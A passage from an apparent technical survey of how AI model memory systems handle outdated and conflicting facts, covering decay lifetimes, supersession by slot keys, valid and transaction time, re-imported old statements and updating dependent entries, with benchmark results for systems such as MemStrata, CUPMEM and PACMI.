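Zhu and Wu use three stores: a timeline of events, a network of people and projects, and a collection of lasting facts that the software builds from the user's own notes. The software searches each store separately and combines the answers. The whole system scored 95.60% on LongMemEval, 0.73 percentage points above the best earlier result they found. That score doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the stores.

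Separate stores can also hide a conflict. If the user's notes give Newark as the home airport and the timeline records the switch to JFK, a search of each store returns only that store's answer. The software has to compare the results before the model replies, using the same source order and fact labels that a single store would need.

### Pinned profiles and the decay exemption

A pinned profile is a short list of facts that the software adds to every prompt, or reads directly, without a similarity search. It suits facts that matter even when the request doesn't mention them, such as an allergy. Memobase keeps its profile in named slots, each holding one current value.

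One value per slot is enough to record a simple change of airport, but not two airports that apply under different conditions. This probably explains Memobase's low score of 24.3% on conditional conflicts. Tao and colleagues increased the number of entries they fetched from two to five, and Memobase's retrieval on those questions didn't improve, so the conditions may never have been stored in a usable form.

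A profile also gives an outdated fact a privileged place. In the earlier OpenClaw example, where MEMORY.md keeps its full score and the dated correction decays, the gap grows like this:

| Days since the correction | Newark, in the exempt file | JFK, in the dated log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 90 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ranking is wrong from the first day, but the user may not notice until later. At first, both entries are likely to be in the memory block, and a good model can infer that JFK replaced Newark. After a month, any recent note that scores above 0.39 can outrank the correction, and once enough of them do, the block includes Newark but not JFK.

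If the user writes the correction as a full sentence and it scores 0.90, it stays ahead of the Newark memory for only about two days. Source weights of 1.0 and 0.9 don't solve this, because the Newark memory still scores 0.774 after a month.

The exemption is reasonable, but it should not depend on which file a memory is stored in. When a correction concerns a fact in the profile, the software should update the profile at once or give the correction the same exemption. If it can do neither, it should at least compare each profile entry with newer statements about the same fact before using the entry.

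### Lifetimes set by type

Instead of exempting some facts and applying one half-life to everything else, a builder can give each type of fact its own lifetime. Mullick and Tüzün sort facts into ten categories, with an eleventh for anything that doesn't fit. These are some of their rules:

| Category | Half-life | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 19 days | Replace only on a confident contradiction |
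| Health | 12 days | Keep chronic conditions; let short illnesses expire |
| Preferences and habits | 6 days | Replace when a new value arrives for the same fact |
| Obligations | 5 days | Rise as the deadline approaches, then expire |
| Travel and other logistics | 4 days | Expire after the event |

For many facts, the rules in the last column matter more than the half-lives. "Flight at 6am tomorrow" is vital until the flight leaves and almost worthless afterwards. A system can represent that sudden drop by storing the event time, but not by using a smooth decay curve. A memory of a deadline becomes more important as the date approaches, which ordinary decay can't represent.

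The software has to classify the fact itself, not the conversation around it. Mullick and Tüzün give the example "I changed my last name while updating my insurance paperwork". The paperwork is an obligation, but the new name belongs under identity, and the software should keep it much longer.

Filing two versions of one fact under different categories recreates the profile problem. Suppose the software files "User's home airport is Newark" under identity, with a half-life of 19 days, and "Use JFK from now on" under logistics, with a half-life of 4 days. The user made the first statement 60 days before the second, and their similarity scores are 0.86 and 0.78. If the software multiplies similarity by decay, JFK leads at first, but Newark overtakes it about 15 days after the correction. If both entries were under preferences, they would decay at the same rate and JFK would stay ahead, so a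 correction should take its category from the entry it corrects.

The categories seem to add less than the expiry and replacement rules. When Mullick and Tüzün removed the categories and kept simple rules for replaced, expired and retracted facts, the share of correct answers didn't change significantly, though the model made about twice as many false statements. On BEAM, a test they didn't design, the full system answered 29 of 70 questions about contradictions correctly, and 19 when it treated all facts as one category.

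Across four abilities on BEAM, correct answers rose from 118 out of 280 with one memory category to 133 with seven, then levelled off. But repeated runs of the full system ranged from 125 to 131, so small differences between versions mean little. The system answered 135 correctly with all the lifetime and replacement rules switched off, largely because those rules had sometimes retired values that were still current.

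### Learning lifetimes from data

A builder could also measure how long each type of fact lasts. *Not All Memories Age the Same* estimates this from how often a fact comes up and how much its value changes between mentions. A blood pressure reading comes up often and changes each time, so it gets a short lifetime. A genetic mutation may appear in a patient's record only once, so counting mentions alone would rank it low, but it gets a long lifetime because it never changes.

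The method produced sensible groups from real and simulated records. In 107 Wikipedia articles, opening sentences lasted a median of 43 days, while fields in summary boxes lasted about ten years. Retrieval results on a simulated store were less encouraging. NDCG@5 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when current facts fill the top five places, especially the first ones. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first current fact.

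| Method | NDCG@5 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting by age | 0.274 | 0.457 |
| One decay rate for everything | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Lifetimes by type | 0.241 | 0.233 |
| Lifetimes by type, setting and individual | 0.260 | 0.268 |

A single decay rate made the results much worse. Separate lifetimes repaired most of the damage on the first measure, but neither method beat ignoring age. Both did far worse than ignoring age on the second measure, which matters for an assistant that reads only the top few entries. The test used 200 simulated queries, so it isn't strong evidence about personal assistants, but it gives no reason to expect that lifetimes alone will put the current fact first.

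In the records, values that had already lasted a long time were also usually less likely to change soon. A user who has flown from JFK for five years will probably do so next month, while one who switched last week may switch back. Exponential decay assumes that both users are equally likely to switch.

Expected lifetimes are most useful for deciding when to check a fact that nobody has corrected. For example, a four-year-old address may be worth confirming with the user before the assistant sends a parcel there. Lifetimes don't help the assistant choose between Newark and JFK, because both values are of the same type and have the same lifetime.

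### How little evidence supports a source order

The ranking at the start of this section is based mostly on argument. MemConflict compares changes, contradictions and conditions, but its conflicting values all appear in conversations, so it doesn't test whether a user's statement should override a document. MAP-Graph uses differences in trust, but its workplace agents are simulated and the trust labels are supplied.

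*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (May 2026) found no existing benchmark that tested how to resolve conflicts between different kinds of personal-memory source. It also describes how each source tends to distort certain facts in a certain direction, which is a reason to doubt that one weight per source can be enough. A calendar, for example, may overstate how often the user travels because it lists trips they cancelled, but it could still be the best record of when a trip was due to start. Lowering the calendar's weight for every question would also discount its information about start dates.

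A builder should treat any set of source weights as a guess and test it on conflicts between sources that occur in the application. The most useful test cases are those where a trusted source is wrong, such as when a user misremembers a flight time, because they show whether the ranking needs an exception.

### When to ask the user

Some conflicts can't be resolved from the stored memories alone. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 such conflicts for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*. In 193, the right choice depends on a circumstance that the request doesn't mention. In 121, the user keeps changing their behaviour, for example by starting and abandoning the same sleep schedule. In the other 227, sources disagree and nothing shows which has authority. For example, a user who wants to file an insurance claim has a written policy and an unconfirmed spoken exception to it.

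A fixed rule gives an answer in all of these cases anyway. Yang and colleagues tried strict recency on the changing habits, a majority vote on the missing circumstances and a fixed source order on the disagreements. Each rule returned one value every time. The majority vote was tied in 28.0% of its cases, so some of those answers had little support.

Language models detected the conflicts more reliably than they acted on them. Yang and colleagues gave five models all the relevant memories and scored their replies out of 20. None reached 15, and every model scored lowest on asking for the missing information. In many replies, the model described the conflict and then made a recommendation without finding out which circumstance applied.

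Memory software can also remove the disagreement before it reaches the model. Letta kept the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and MemOS, the best system on MemConflict, in only 46.2%. If the software keeps only one of two conflicting airports, the assistant has no reason to ask the user which is right.

Yang and colleagues improved some of the replies by having the model choose an action before writing. It could commit to an answer, give one for each circumstance, ask the user, check a source, wait, or suggest something easy to undo. They told it to take the least cautious action that the evidence justified, and to be more careful where a mistake would do more harm. Some improvement was likely because the scoring rewards this kind of caution. The gains varied between models.

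For the travel assistant, the choice might work out like this:

| What the memory contains | Request | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| The user's Newark statement and later switch to JFK | Book a flight | Use JFK without asking |
| The switch to JFK and a travel site's email giving Newark | Book a flight | Use JFK without asking |
| JFK for work, Newark for family visits | Book a flight to Denver, with no reason given | Ask whether the trip is for work |
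| The same | Compare typical fares to Denver | Give fares from both airports |
| Two statements from the user, with no dates | Buy a ticket that can't be refunded | Ask which airport is current |

MAP-Graph requires more trust in a memory when a mistake would be more serious. The most trusted supporting memory needs a trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. If its trust is 0.70, an assistant could draft an itinerary from JFK but would have to check before buying the ticket. The exact values are arbitrary, but raising the threshold with the risk avoids both needless questions and risky guesses.

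The assistant should ask about the specific choice, as in "Is this a work trip, or are you visiting your parents?" A general question such as "Can you confirm your preferences?" leaves the user to work out which detail is missing. The software should then store the reply as the user's own statement, along with the kind of trip it applies to, so that the assistant doesn't ask again before the next trip.

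## Retiring the old entry when the correction arrives

Recency weights and source rankings leave the Newark entry in the search, so the correction has to outrank it on every request. With supersession, the software marks the old entry as replaced by the correction when the correction arrives, and ordinary searches skip the old entry from then on. It stays in the store for questions about the past.

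### Supersession step by step

Suppose the user asked for Newark on 10 January and wrote "No, use JFK from now on" on 3 June. When the software processes the new message overnight, it works through six steps:

1. It extracts the fact "User's departure airport is JFK", using the earlier conversation to work out what "use" refers to.
2. It assigns a slot key, a label naming what the fact is about. Here the key is "user, departure airport" and the value is JFK.
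3. It looks up the active entry with the same key and finds Newark.
4. It compares the two values. They differ, so it closes the Newark entry by giving it an end date.
5. It stores JFK as the active entry and adds a link from the Newark entry to it.
6. It takes the Newark entry out of the ordinary search and keeps it as history.

If the new value had also been Newark, the software would have recorded the repetition and changed nothing else. If no active entry had the same key, the software would have stored JFK as a new fact.

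The lookup in step 3 compares labels instead of relying on similarity thresholds, which couldn't separate corrections from restatements. MemStrata, the memory product that Yadav sells, works this way. It splits a sentence such as "The service runs on port 8000" into a subject, a relation and a value. The subject and relation form the key, and a new value for that key closes the old one without a language model call.

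Deng and Sinchaisri prove that a store following this rule never has more than one active value per key, provided that it starts that way and applies updates one at a time. This holds because each update closes the active entry and opens its replacement in a single operation. The proof doesn't show that the active value is true, since a wrong value that arrives last becomes the only active one.

Some facts can have several values at once. "User is allergic to shellfish" must not close "User is allergic to peanuts", so either the slot for allergies has to accept more than one value or each allergy needs its own key. Other updates, such as a cancelled meeting, give no new value. Deng and Sinchaisri's test uses "cancelled" as the meeting's new value, so a cancellation can close the old time in the usual way.

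### When a fact holds and when the software recorded it

Database designers distinguish the period during which a fact holds in the world, called valid time, from the period during which the database treats it as current, called transaction time. For the two airport entries, the dates might be:

| Entry | Holds from | Holds until | Active in the store from | Active in the store until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
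| Newark | 10 January | 3 June | 11 January | 4 June |
| JFK | 3 June | No end date | 4 June | Still active |

The assistant needs valid time to answer "Which airport did I use in March?" To find out why the assistant suggested Newark on the evening of 3 June, a developer needs transaction time, which shows that the software hadn't processed the correction yet.

The date a user reports a change and the date it takes effect can be months apart. If the user writes in June, "Use Philadelphia from September", the software should store the new airport immediately but keep JFK current until September. A store with only one set of dates would switch too early. A user might also mention in June that they switched to JFK in April, and then the Newark entry should end in April.

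An entry created by an extraction error needs no end date, because it was never true. The software should mark it as never true and keep the record of when the assistant relied on it.

Many systems track only part of this. In Deng and Sinchaisri's store, the dates on an entry show when the software treated it as active. MemStrata has fields for valid time, but Yadav's tests used arrival order instead of dates. Arrival order fails when an old message arrives late, as in Deng and Sinchaisri's test with out-of-order messages. Ordering the updates in that test by the date of each statement reversed the entire loss in clean retrieval. Every date in the test was correct, but a builder can't assume that dates in imported text will be.

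### Overwriting, closing or only adding

Closing an entry is one of three common ways to handle a correction:

| Method | Current airport | Previous airport | If the software matched the wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite or delete the old entry | JFK | Unknown | A true fact is gone |
| Close it and keep the history | JFK | Newark | The software can reopen the entry |
| Only add the new entry | JFK or Newark, depending on the search and the model | Newark, if the model can work out the order | No entry is lost, because nothing was matched |

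Deng and Sinchaisri list Zep and Mem0's 2025 design among the systems that close an old value when a new one arrives. Zep stores memories as a graph of linked facts and uses a language model to judge whether the old and new values contradict each other. Mem0's current automatic extraction, however, only adds entries.

Yadav switched off supersession in MemStrata, so the system added new entries without retiring old ones. Average accuracy on four tests of changed facts fell from 99% to 33%, almost the same as the 32% for plain similarity search.

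Removing too much also causes errors. An early version of MemStrata merged similar entries to save space and correctly answered 62% of questions about unchanged project facts, compared with 86% for plain search. The later version keeps entries that differ without contradicting each other, and it scored 82%.

Closing an entry doesn't satisfy a request to forget it. If a user asks the assistant to delete an old address and the assistant only closes the entry, the address stays in the history, and other records may contain information derived from it. Deng and Sinchaisri warn that a deployed system must handle deletion separately.

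### How well it works with the right keys

Yadav ran MemStrata on the four tests of changed software facts described earlier. The table shows the share of correct answers when the model could decline to answer and when it had to give one:

| What changed | Plain search, may decline | MemStrata, may decline | Plain search, must answer | MemStrata, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names | 43% | 100% | 63% | 93% |
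| Configuration settings | 25% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Versions of other software | 20% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Programming interfaces | 40% | 95% | 65% | 95% |

In Yadav's headline comparison, the model could decline to answer. MemStrata scored 95–100%, while plain search, with or without a reranker, scored 20–47%. Much of that gap came from refusals. When the model had to answer, plain search scored 63–85%, so MemStrata still did better, but by much less. MemStrata gave the old value for at most one question in any test.

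Yadav also tried detecting contradictions with similarity scores and a language-model judge. When allowed to decline to answer, those versions gave the old value for 25–60% of the questions, more often than plain search did in all four tests.

The tests suit MemStrata unusually well. The two statements differ only in the value, so the software almost always gives them the same key, and about 97% of the replacements worked. On messier sentences, extraction worked only about 44% of the time. Yadav judged that test flawed and left out its results. Yadav's commercial interest is another reason to look for independent evidence.

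Deng and Sinchaisri gave the same facts to a store that used slot keys and one that ignored them. Without keys, 70.3% of the memory blocks contained a value that had been replaced. With correct keys, none of the 1,200 blocks did, which suggests a true rate of no more than about 0.5%. The errors that remained all involved people who shared a first name.

They also compared several ways of searching the store:

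| Search method | Blocks with a replaced value | Clean retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 71.5% | 15.5% |
| Keyword search with recency weighting | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Keyword search of active entries only | 0% | 77.4% |
| Embedding search | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Embedding search of active entries only | 0% | 83.4% |

Recency weighting removed only a small share of the replaced values, while restricting the search to active entries removed all of them. Choosing which entries to search mattered much more than choosing between keywords and embeddings. But the facts were simulated and had known slots, and the software had the right key for each one.

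### When the software assigns the wrong key

A slot key can fail in two ways. If the software files JFK under "user, preferred airport" and Newark under "user, departure airport", it misses the match and both entries stay active. If it files "User's meeting is in room 12" under the key for the meeting's time, it closes the entry for the time, and the assistant loses a fact that nobody corrected.

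Deng and Sinchaisri introduced both kinds of error on purpose:

| Error introduced | Clean retrieval | Replaced value in the block | Current value no longer active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% of matches missed | 79.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 20% of matches missed | 57.9% | 37.0% | 0% |
| 5% of entries wrongly merged | 79.5% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| 20% of entries wrongly merged | 55.3% | 19.3% | 22.5% |

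Missed matches and wrong merges reduce clean retrieval by about the same amount when they occur at the same rate, but a wrong merge does more harm. After a missed match, the current value is still active, so the model may receive both airports and choose correctly. After a wrong merge, the search can't find the current value, and nothing in the memory block shows that it is missing.

If the key is too broad, an update can close entries that are still correct. In one test, each of 24 people had two regular meetings, a "standup" and a "sync". With a single key for each person's meetings, every update to one meeting closed the other, and the memory block contained the right time for only half the requests. Adding the meeting's name to the key fixed this. If the key is too narrow, a correction may leave the old entry open. For example, if the user was planning a holiday when they asked for Newark,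 the software might file the request under "user, departure airport, holidays", and a later "use JFK from now on" may not match it.

### Keys written by a language model

Deng and Sinchaisri then tested whether language models could assign the keys. They had a model reword the messages and gave 1,268 of them to a simple rule-based program and to four models. All five chose from a fixed set of slots:

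| What assigned the keys | Messages with no key | Messages in the wrong slot | Current value no longer active | Clean retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 245 | 0 | 4.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 7 | 88 | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 11 | 93 | 34.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 5 | 13 | 27.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 25 | 38 | 30.7% | 59.3% |
| No keys | – | – | 4.7% | 24.3% |

The rules missed about a fifth of the messages but never chose a wrong slot, and they produced the cleanest memory blocks. Deng and Sinchaisri conclude that avoiding wrong slots matters more than catching every revision.

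Messages filed in the wrong slot probably don't explain the whole difference. Qwen2.5 7B misfiled only 13 messages, each of which could hide only one or two values, yet the current value was missing for about 198 of 720 requests (27.5%). Something else in the way the software applied the models' keys must have removed many of those values.

The experiment also tested an updater modelled on Mem0's 2025 design, which shows a language model the new fact and the five most similar active facts, then asks what to do with the new fact. With models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, clean retrieval ranged from 29.2% to 59.6%. Stronger models would probably do better with either method, but the experiment didn't include any.

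Real conversations are harder because nobody supplies the list of slots. Deng and Sinchaisri tested this on the 32 update questions from LongMemEval that they could label exactly. One model assigned 1,025 different keys to 1,198 messages. It didn't give the old and new statements the same key for any of the 32 questions.

Showing the model some existing keys produced two matches out of 32, or 6.2%, and no method tested did better. It also raised the share of keys that linked messages from unrelated questions, from 4.2% to 29.4%, and such links can cause wrong merges. Between 59% and 72% of the memory blocks still contained a replaced value, about the same as with no updating. With only 32 questions, small differences between the methods mean little, but two matches are clearly too few to rely on.

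Some changes have no obvious slot. Yadav's extraction software could express only 130 of 707 software fixes (18%) as one value replacing another, and most of the others changed how a program behaved. Similarly, a user might say "Early flights have been harder since the baby arrived", which affects bookings without replacing any stored value. Matching by slot key also misses facts that depended on the old airport, such as a saved driving time.

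A sensible compromise is to define a short list of slots for facts that users often correct and the assistant often uses, such as departure airport and home address. The software can then retire an old value when the correction clearly belongs to the same slot. For everything else, it can keep both entries and use their dates and sources to choose between them.

### Matching without a list of slots

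Other systems compare the new fact with a few stored ones to determine whether it replaces any of them. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps. A keyword search finds the two most relevant active entries. The software then compares patterns in the language model's internal activity to check whether the new fact and each entry concern the same subject. If they seem to, the model classifies the new fact as an update or a different fact.

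They stored 100 facts, revised 50 of them, and asked about the revised ones, for a total of 150 revised facts per model. The table shows the share of correct answers. "Steering" is an adjustment to the model's internal activity that makes it rely on relevant notes:

| Model and memory | Old versions kept | Old versions retired automatically | Old versions retired with perfect matching |
|---|---|---|---|
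| Qwen3-8B, notes only | 33.3% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, notes and steering | 34.0% | 82.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, notes only | 70.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, notes and steering | 41.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

Automatic retirement helped in three of the four cases. With Qwen and steering, the share of answers giving the old value fell from 54.7% to 10.0%. All the links Qwen made were right, but it missed 14% of the updates.

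Llama without steering did worse after old entries were retired, even with perfect matching. This is probably because the test uses made-up facts that contradict what the model learned in training, and Llama often answers from its training instead of the note. It also answered only 45.3% of questions about unrevised facts correctly. As with MemoryAgentBench, this problem shouldn't arise with a memory like a user's choice of airport.

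Both checks were necessary. Without the subject check, about half of Llama's links were wrong. Without the model's judgement, the software wrongly retired 47% of the entries in a store with several facts about each subject.

Even with both checks, Llama wrongly retired 34% of entries in libraries with many facts per subject. This is the most worrying result for a personal assistant, because most of its entries are about one person. "User flies from JFK" and "User lives in Queens" share a subject, but neither replaces the other, so the software has to keep both. The subject check also needs access to the model's internal activity, which developers don't have when they use a commercial model over the internet.

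*MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious method. The software considers retiring an entry only if its cosine similarity to a newer one is at least 0.85 and a simple word-based detector finds a sign of conflict, such as a negation. A language model then judges the pair three times with different instructions, one of which is to look for any way the old entry could still be true. The software retires the entry if at least two of the three judgements are for retirement, and it can reverse the decision later.

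The first filter could miss the airport correction. "No, use JFK from now on" contains a sign of conflict, but it is so short that its similarity to the Newark entry may be below 0.85. Rewriting it as "User flies from JFK" raises the similarity but removes the word "No". In Yadav's set of 98 pairs, contradictions averaged a similarity of only 0.81, although that test used a different embedding model.

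In a preliminary test on ten long conversations, MEMOIR retired 24 entries and prevented 68 of 82 stale retrievals. A separate check found no mistakes among the 24, but with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as 11.7%. Anand and colleagues leave a full-scale test to future work. MEMOIR looks for entries to retire only once every eight requests, so the assistant could offer Newark several more times after the correction.

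### Deciding when the question arrives

Software can also wait for a question before deciding which facts are out of date. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system called RD-Forget that keeps every original message. For each question, a language model reads the history, extracts the relevant facts and groups them into slots. RD-Forget leaves replaced values out of the memory block when the question is about the present and can restore them when it is about the past.

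This makes consistent keys easier to produce, because the model only has to name the slots for a handful of facts in one prompt, without matching names it used in earlier prompts. Each slot also includes a scope, so if a user wants to learn Python and then rejects one course, the rejection replaces that option and leaves the wider goal in place.

Li and Li tested the full system and several altered versions with a model called GPT-5.6-Luna:

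| Version | Questions on one long conversation | LongMemEval updates | MemoryAgentBench fact changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9% | 93.6% | 74.0% |
| Replaced values left active | 68.6% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| Memory built before the model sees the question | 77.9% | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| No shared slots | 86.0% | 89.7% | 64.0% |

Leaving replaced values active did the most damage in every test, which agrees with Deng and Sinchaisri's results. Removing the shared slots did less damage, perhaps because the model could still extract mostly current facts when it had the question.

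The scores favour RD-Forget in some respects. For LongMemEval, Li and Li supplied only the conversations that contained the answer, so the model didn't have to search months of history. The model also marked its own answers in the first two tests. In everyday use, reading the history for every question would be slow and expensive. A practical version might fetch a generous number of entries first and group only those, but it would depend on the search finding the correction.

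### When an old statement comes back

Suppose the store has closed the Newark entry and the JFK entry is active. The user then imports an old chat containing "I fly from Newark". The software extracts the fact and finds a different value, JFK, under the same key. Following the six steps, it closes the JFK entry and makes Newark active again.

Yadav measured this failure with the 130 changed software facts from the earlier test of recency. The store received all the old statements, then all the new ones, and then exact copies of the old ones. The right answers stayed the same, because rereading an old file doesn't change the software it describes:

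| Method | Correct before the repeat | Correct after the repeat | Old value given after the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 61.5% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Search results sorted by date | 50.8% | 6.9% | 73.9% |
| MemStrata | 98.5% | 10.8% | 88.5% |
| MemStrata with a guard | Not reported | 97.7% | 0.8% |

After the repeat, MemStrata gave the old value far more often than plain search did, because it had retired the current value, which plain search could still find.

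As a guard, the software checks whether it has already retired a value for the same key before making that value active. If it has, the current value stays in place. Newark is among the retired airports, so the imported chat leaves JFK active.

But the guard also blocks a real change of mind. If the user moves back to New Jersey and asks for Newark again, the software will keep booking from JFK. Yadav proves that no rule based only on keys, values and their order can avoid this problem. Consider two histories:

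- The user asks for Newark, switches to JFK, and later imports an old chat that mentions Newark. The right answer is JFK.
- The user asks for Newark, switches to JFK, and later switches back to Newark. The right answer is Newark.

In both histories, the software receives the same key with the values Newark, JFK, Newark in that order. A fixed rule gives the same output for the same input, so it must be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. If the software picks JFK with probability p, it is right with probability p in the first history and at most 1 − p in the second, so it can't do better than 50% in both. A stronger language model can't solve the problem if it receives only this sequence.

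Yadav's test contained no real reversals, so the 97.7% shows the guard's benefit but not the errors it would make on them. Yadav also tested the guard only after seeing the failure, and on the same 130 cases. The guard is wrong on real reversals and right on all other returning values, while the unguarded rule does the opposite, so the guard is better only when fewer than half of returning values are real reversals.

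That share probably depends on the source. Imported chats, emails and the assistant's own summaries usually repeat old information, so the guard makes sense for them. A new message from the signed-in user asking for Newark is much more likely to reflect a real change.

The software should therefore pass on the details that distinguish the two histories. If the statement is dated before the switch to JFK, the imported chat is old. Wording such as "go back to Newark" shows that the user knows about the switch and wants to reverse it. If the user types only "Book me from Newark on Friday", the assistant can book that flight from Newark and ask whether to use Newark for later trips.

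## Updating copies and facts that depended on the old one

Suppose the software has closed the Newark entry and made JFK the active airport. The assistant can still send the user to Newark, because other stored text may repeat or depend on the old fact. A summary written in March may still include "User flies from Newark". A saved taxi time may be for the drive to Newark even if it doesn't name the airport.

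### Where copies of the old fact survive

The same fact can be in several places, and each needs different treatment:

| Copy | Example | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "User works in sales and flies from Newark" | Rewrite it from the entries that are still active |
| Cached profile | A "home airport" line added to every prompt | Rebuild it as soon as the airport changes |
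| Saved plan | "Next month: Newark to Denver, taxi at 6am" | Check whether the user has already booked |
| Past chat | The message that first asked for Newark | Keep it as history |

Past chats are the hardest to deal with, because the software can extract the old fact from them again. This could happen when a developer improves the extraction prompt and reruns it on old conversations. It can also happen in consumer products. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history when a user turns memory back on after turning it off.

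The guard described in the last section blocks a retired value that comes back under the same slot key, but it won't catch "Newark" in a new summary that has no key. If the software has to reprocess old chats, it should do so in their original order, so that the correction again comes last, and write summaries only after it has processed them all.

In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, the journalist Grush (2026) describes running a stock-market simulation with an assistant and making clear that it was for fun. Almost six months later, while helping to plan real investments, the assistant brought up one of the pretend stocks and reported how much it had gained. It had remembered the stock but not that it was pretend. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

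### Facts that relied on the old one

Some entries never mentioned Newark but were true only because the user flew from there. After the switch to JFK, the software has to give each of them one of three marks:

| Memory entry | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "User parks in the long-stay car park" | Replaced | The user once said, "When I fly from JFK, I park at my sister's" |
| "The taxi to the airport takes 30 minutes" | Unknown | That was the time to Newark, and the store has no time for JFK |
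| "User likes to arrive two hours early" | Still valid | It doesn't depend on the airport |
| "Booked the user's March flight from Newark" | Still valid | It records something that happened |

The taxi entry would not have needed a mark if the software had stored it as "The taxi to Newark takes 30 minutes". That sentence is still true, and the assistant will need it if the user has already booked a flight from Newark for Friday. If the software includes the condition when it stores an entry, fewer entries will need repair later.

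### Following the links

To find the affected entries, the software needs a record of what each one relied on. It can then work outwards from the correction:

1. When it saves an entry, it also saves links to the entries that this one relies on.
2. When a correction retires an entry, it looks up everything that relied on that entry.
3. It marks each of those as replaced, unknown or still valid.
4. It repeats the search from every entry it marked replaced or unknown, and stops at those still valid.
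5. It rewrites the summaries and profiles that used any of the changed entries.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace this idea to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when those reasons no longer held.

An entry can be based on more than one piece of evidence. Suppose the assistant inferred "User lives in New Jersey" from the Newark preference, and the user later mentioned a flat in Hoboken. The switch to JFK removes the first piece of evidence but not the second, so the assistant should keep the entry. If the Newark preference was the only evidence, the assistant should mark the entry as unknown rather than false, because people can change airports without moving.

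### CUPMEM: deciding when the message arrives

In the STALE test, LightMem often found the old entry when a new message came in but almost never judged that it needed updating. CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, makes this judgement a separate step. Whenever a new conversation changes something about the user, a language model checks each old entry that might be affected and decides whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value unknown.

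CUPMEM files its entries under broad areas of the user's life, each divided into slots. It collects candidates for review from the slots the new message changes, other slots the change could affect, and the most closely related entries anywhere in the store. For a user with a broken leg, the changed slots are under health, and the other affected slots should include the daily routine, where the cycling commute is stored. The wider search only determines which entries the model examines, and the model can still keep any of them.

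When the user asks a question, the answering model receives active entries as current facts and stale ones as history. If a slot's current value is unknown, CUPMEM stops the model from using the old value instead.

Both columns below use GPT-4o-mini. In each pair, the first score is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on changes:

| Kind of question | Without a memory system | With CUPMEM |
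|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old fact | 30.0% / 9.5% | 91.0% / 89.0% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 0.0% / 0.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% |
| Mentions neither fact | 11.0% / 1.5% | 32.0% / 43.0% |
| Overall | 8.7% | 68.0% |

The gain is very large, and CUPMEM handled knock-on changes almost as well as direct ones. But it failed most questions of the last kind, where the assistant has to apply the change without any prompting. Those questions are the most like ordinary requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on them with no memory system. A question that names the old fact probably helps CUPMEM find the right slot, whereas with "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" it has to work out that a leg injury is relevant.

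The same team designed the test and the system, which usually makes the system look better than it is. But they finalized CUPMEM's list of areas and slots before the evaluation, and wrote it separately from the topics they used to generate the test.

### PACMI: following recorded links

CUPMEM has a model guess which areas a change could affect. PACMI follows links between individual entries instead. Its links are of two kinds: one entry can support another, or a later decision can use an entry. Applied to the airport example, the switch to JFK would travel like this:

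| Entry | How PACMI reaches it | New state |
|---|---|---|
| "User flies from Newark" | The correction replaces it directly | Superseded |
| "The taxi to the airport takes 30 minutes" | The Newark entry supported it | Needs verification |
| "Order the taxi for 6am" | The plan used the taxi time | Historical only |
| "User's parents live near Newark airport" | No link | Active |

The last row shows an advantage of links over similarity. An entry about the parents' home may be very close in meaning to the Newark preference, but no link connects the two, so PACMI leaves the entry unchanged.

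PACMI then uses these states to adjust the ranking. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the score of an active entry and 0.04 to one that needs verification, and subtracts 0.10 from a historical entry and 0.22 from a superseded one. For a question about the past, it favours historical and superseded entries. It also has a language model check whether the question relies on outdated information. If it does, PACMI puts both the old and current facts into the prompt.

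Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 invented cases with three questions each, about the present, about the past, and with an outdated assumption built in. It answered 99% correctly. The best of the other methods, modelled on A-MEM, managed 90%, and plain similarity search 74%. They then switched off one part at a time:

| Version | All questions correct | Questions about the past correct |
|---|---|---|
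| Full PACMI | 99% | 100% |
| Without following links beyond the first entry | 96% | 99% |
| Without the check for outdated assumptions | 83% | 100% |
| Without keeping history | 77% | 36% |

Following the links made the least difference of the three. Without it, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Most of PACMI's lead came from checking the question's assumptions.

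Dependent facts may still matter, because the test gave them little chance to affect the results. Each case had six old memories, and the model saw five entries at a time, so the new information was in the prompt for 98.7% of the questions. A model that reads about the switch to JFK can often work out that an old taxi time no longer applies. With thousands of entries, it may see the old taxi time but not the switch.

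A more serious limitation is that people supplied the links. Real software would have to create them from conversations, a problem Wang and colleagues leave open. PACMI also requires more model calls, with one extra for each update and up to one extra for each question. The test needed 400 extra calls, compared with 100 for the A-MEM method.

### MEME: what happens without supplied links

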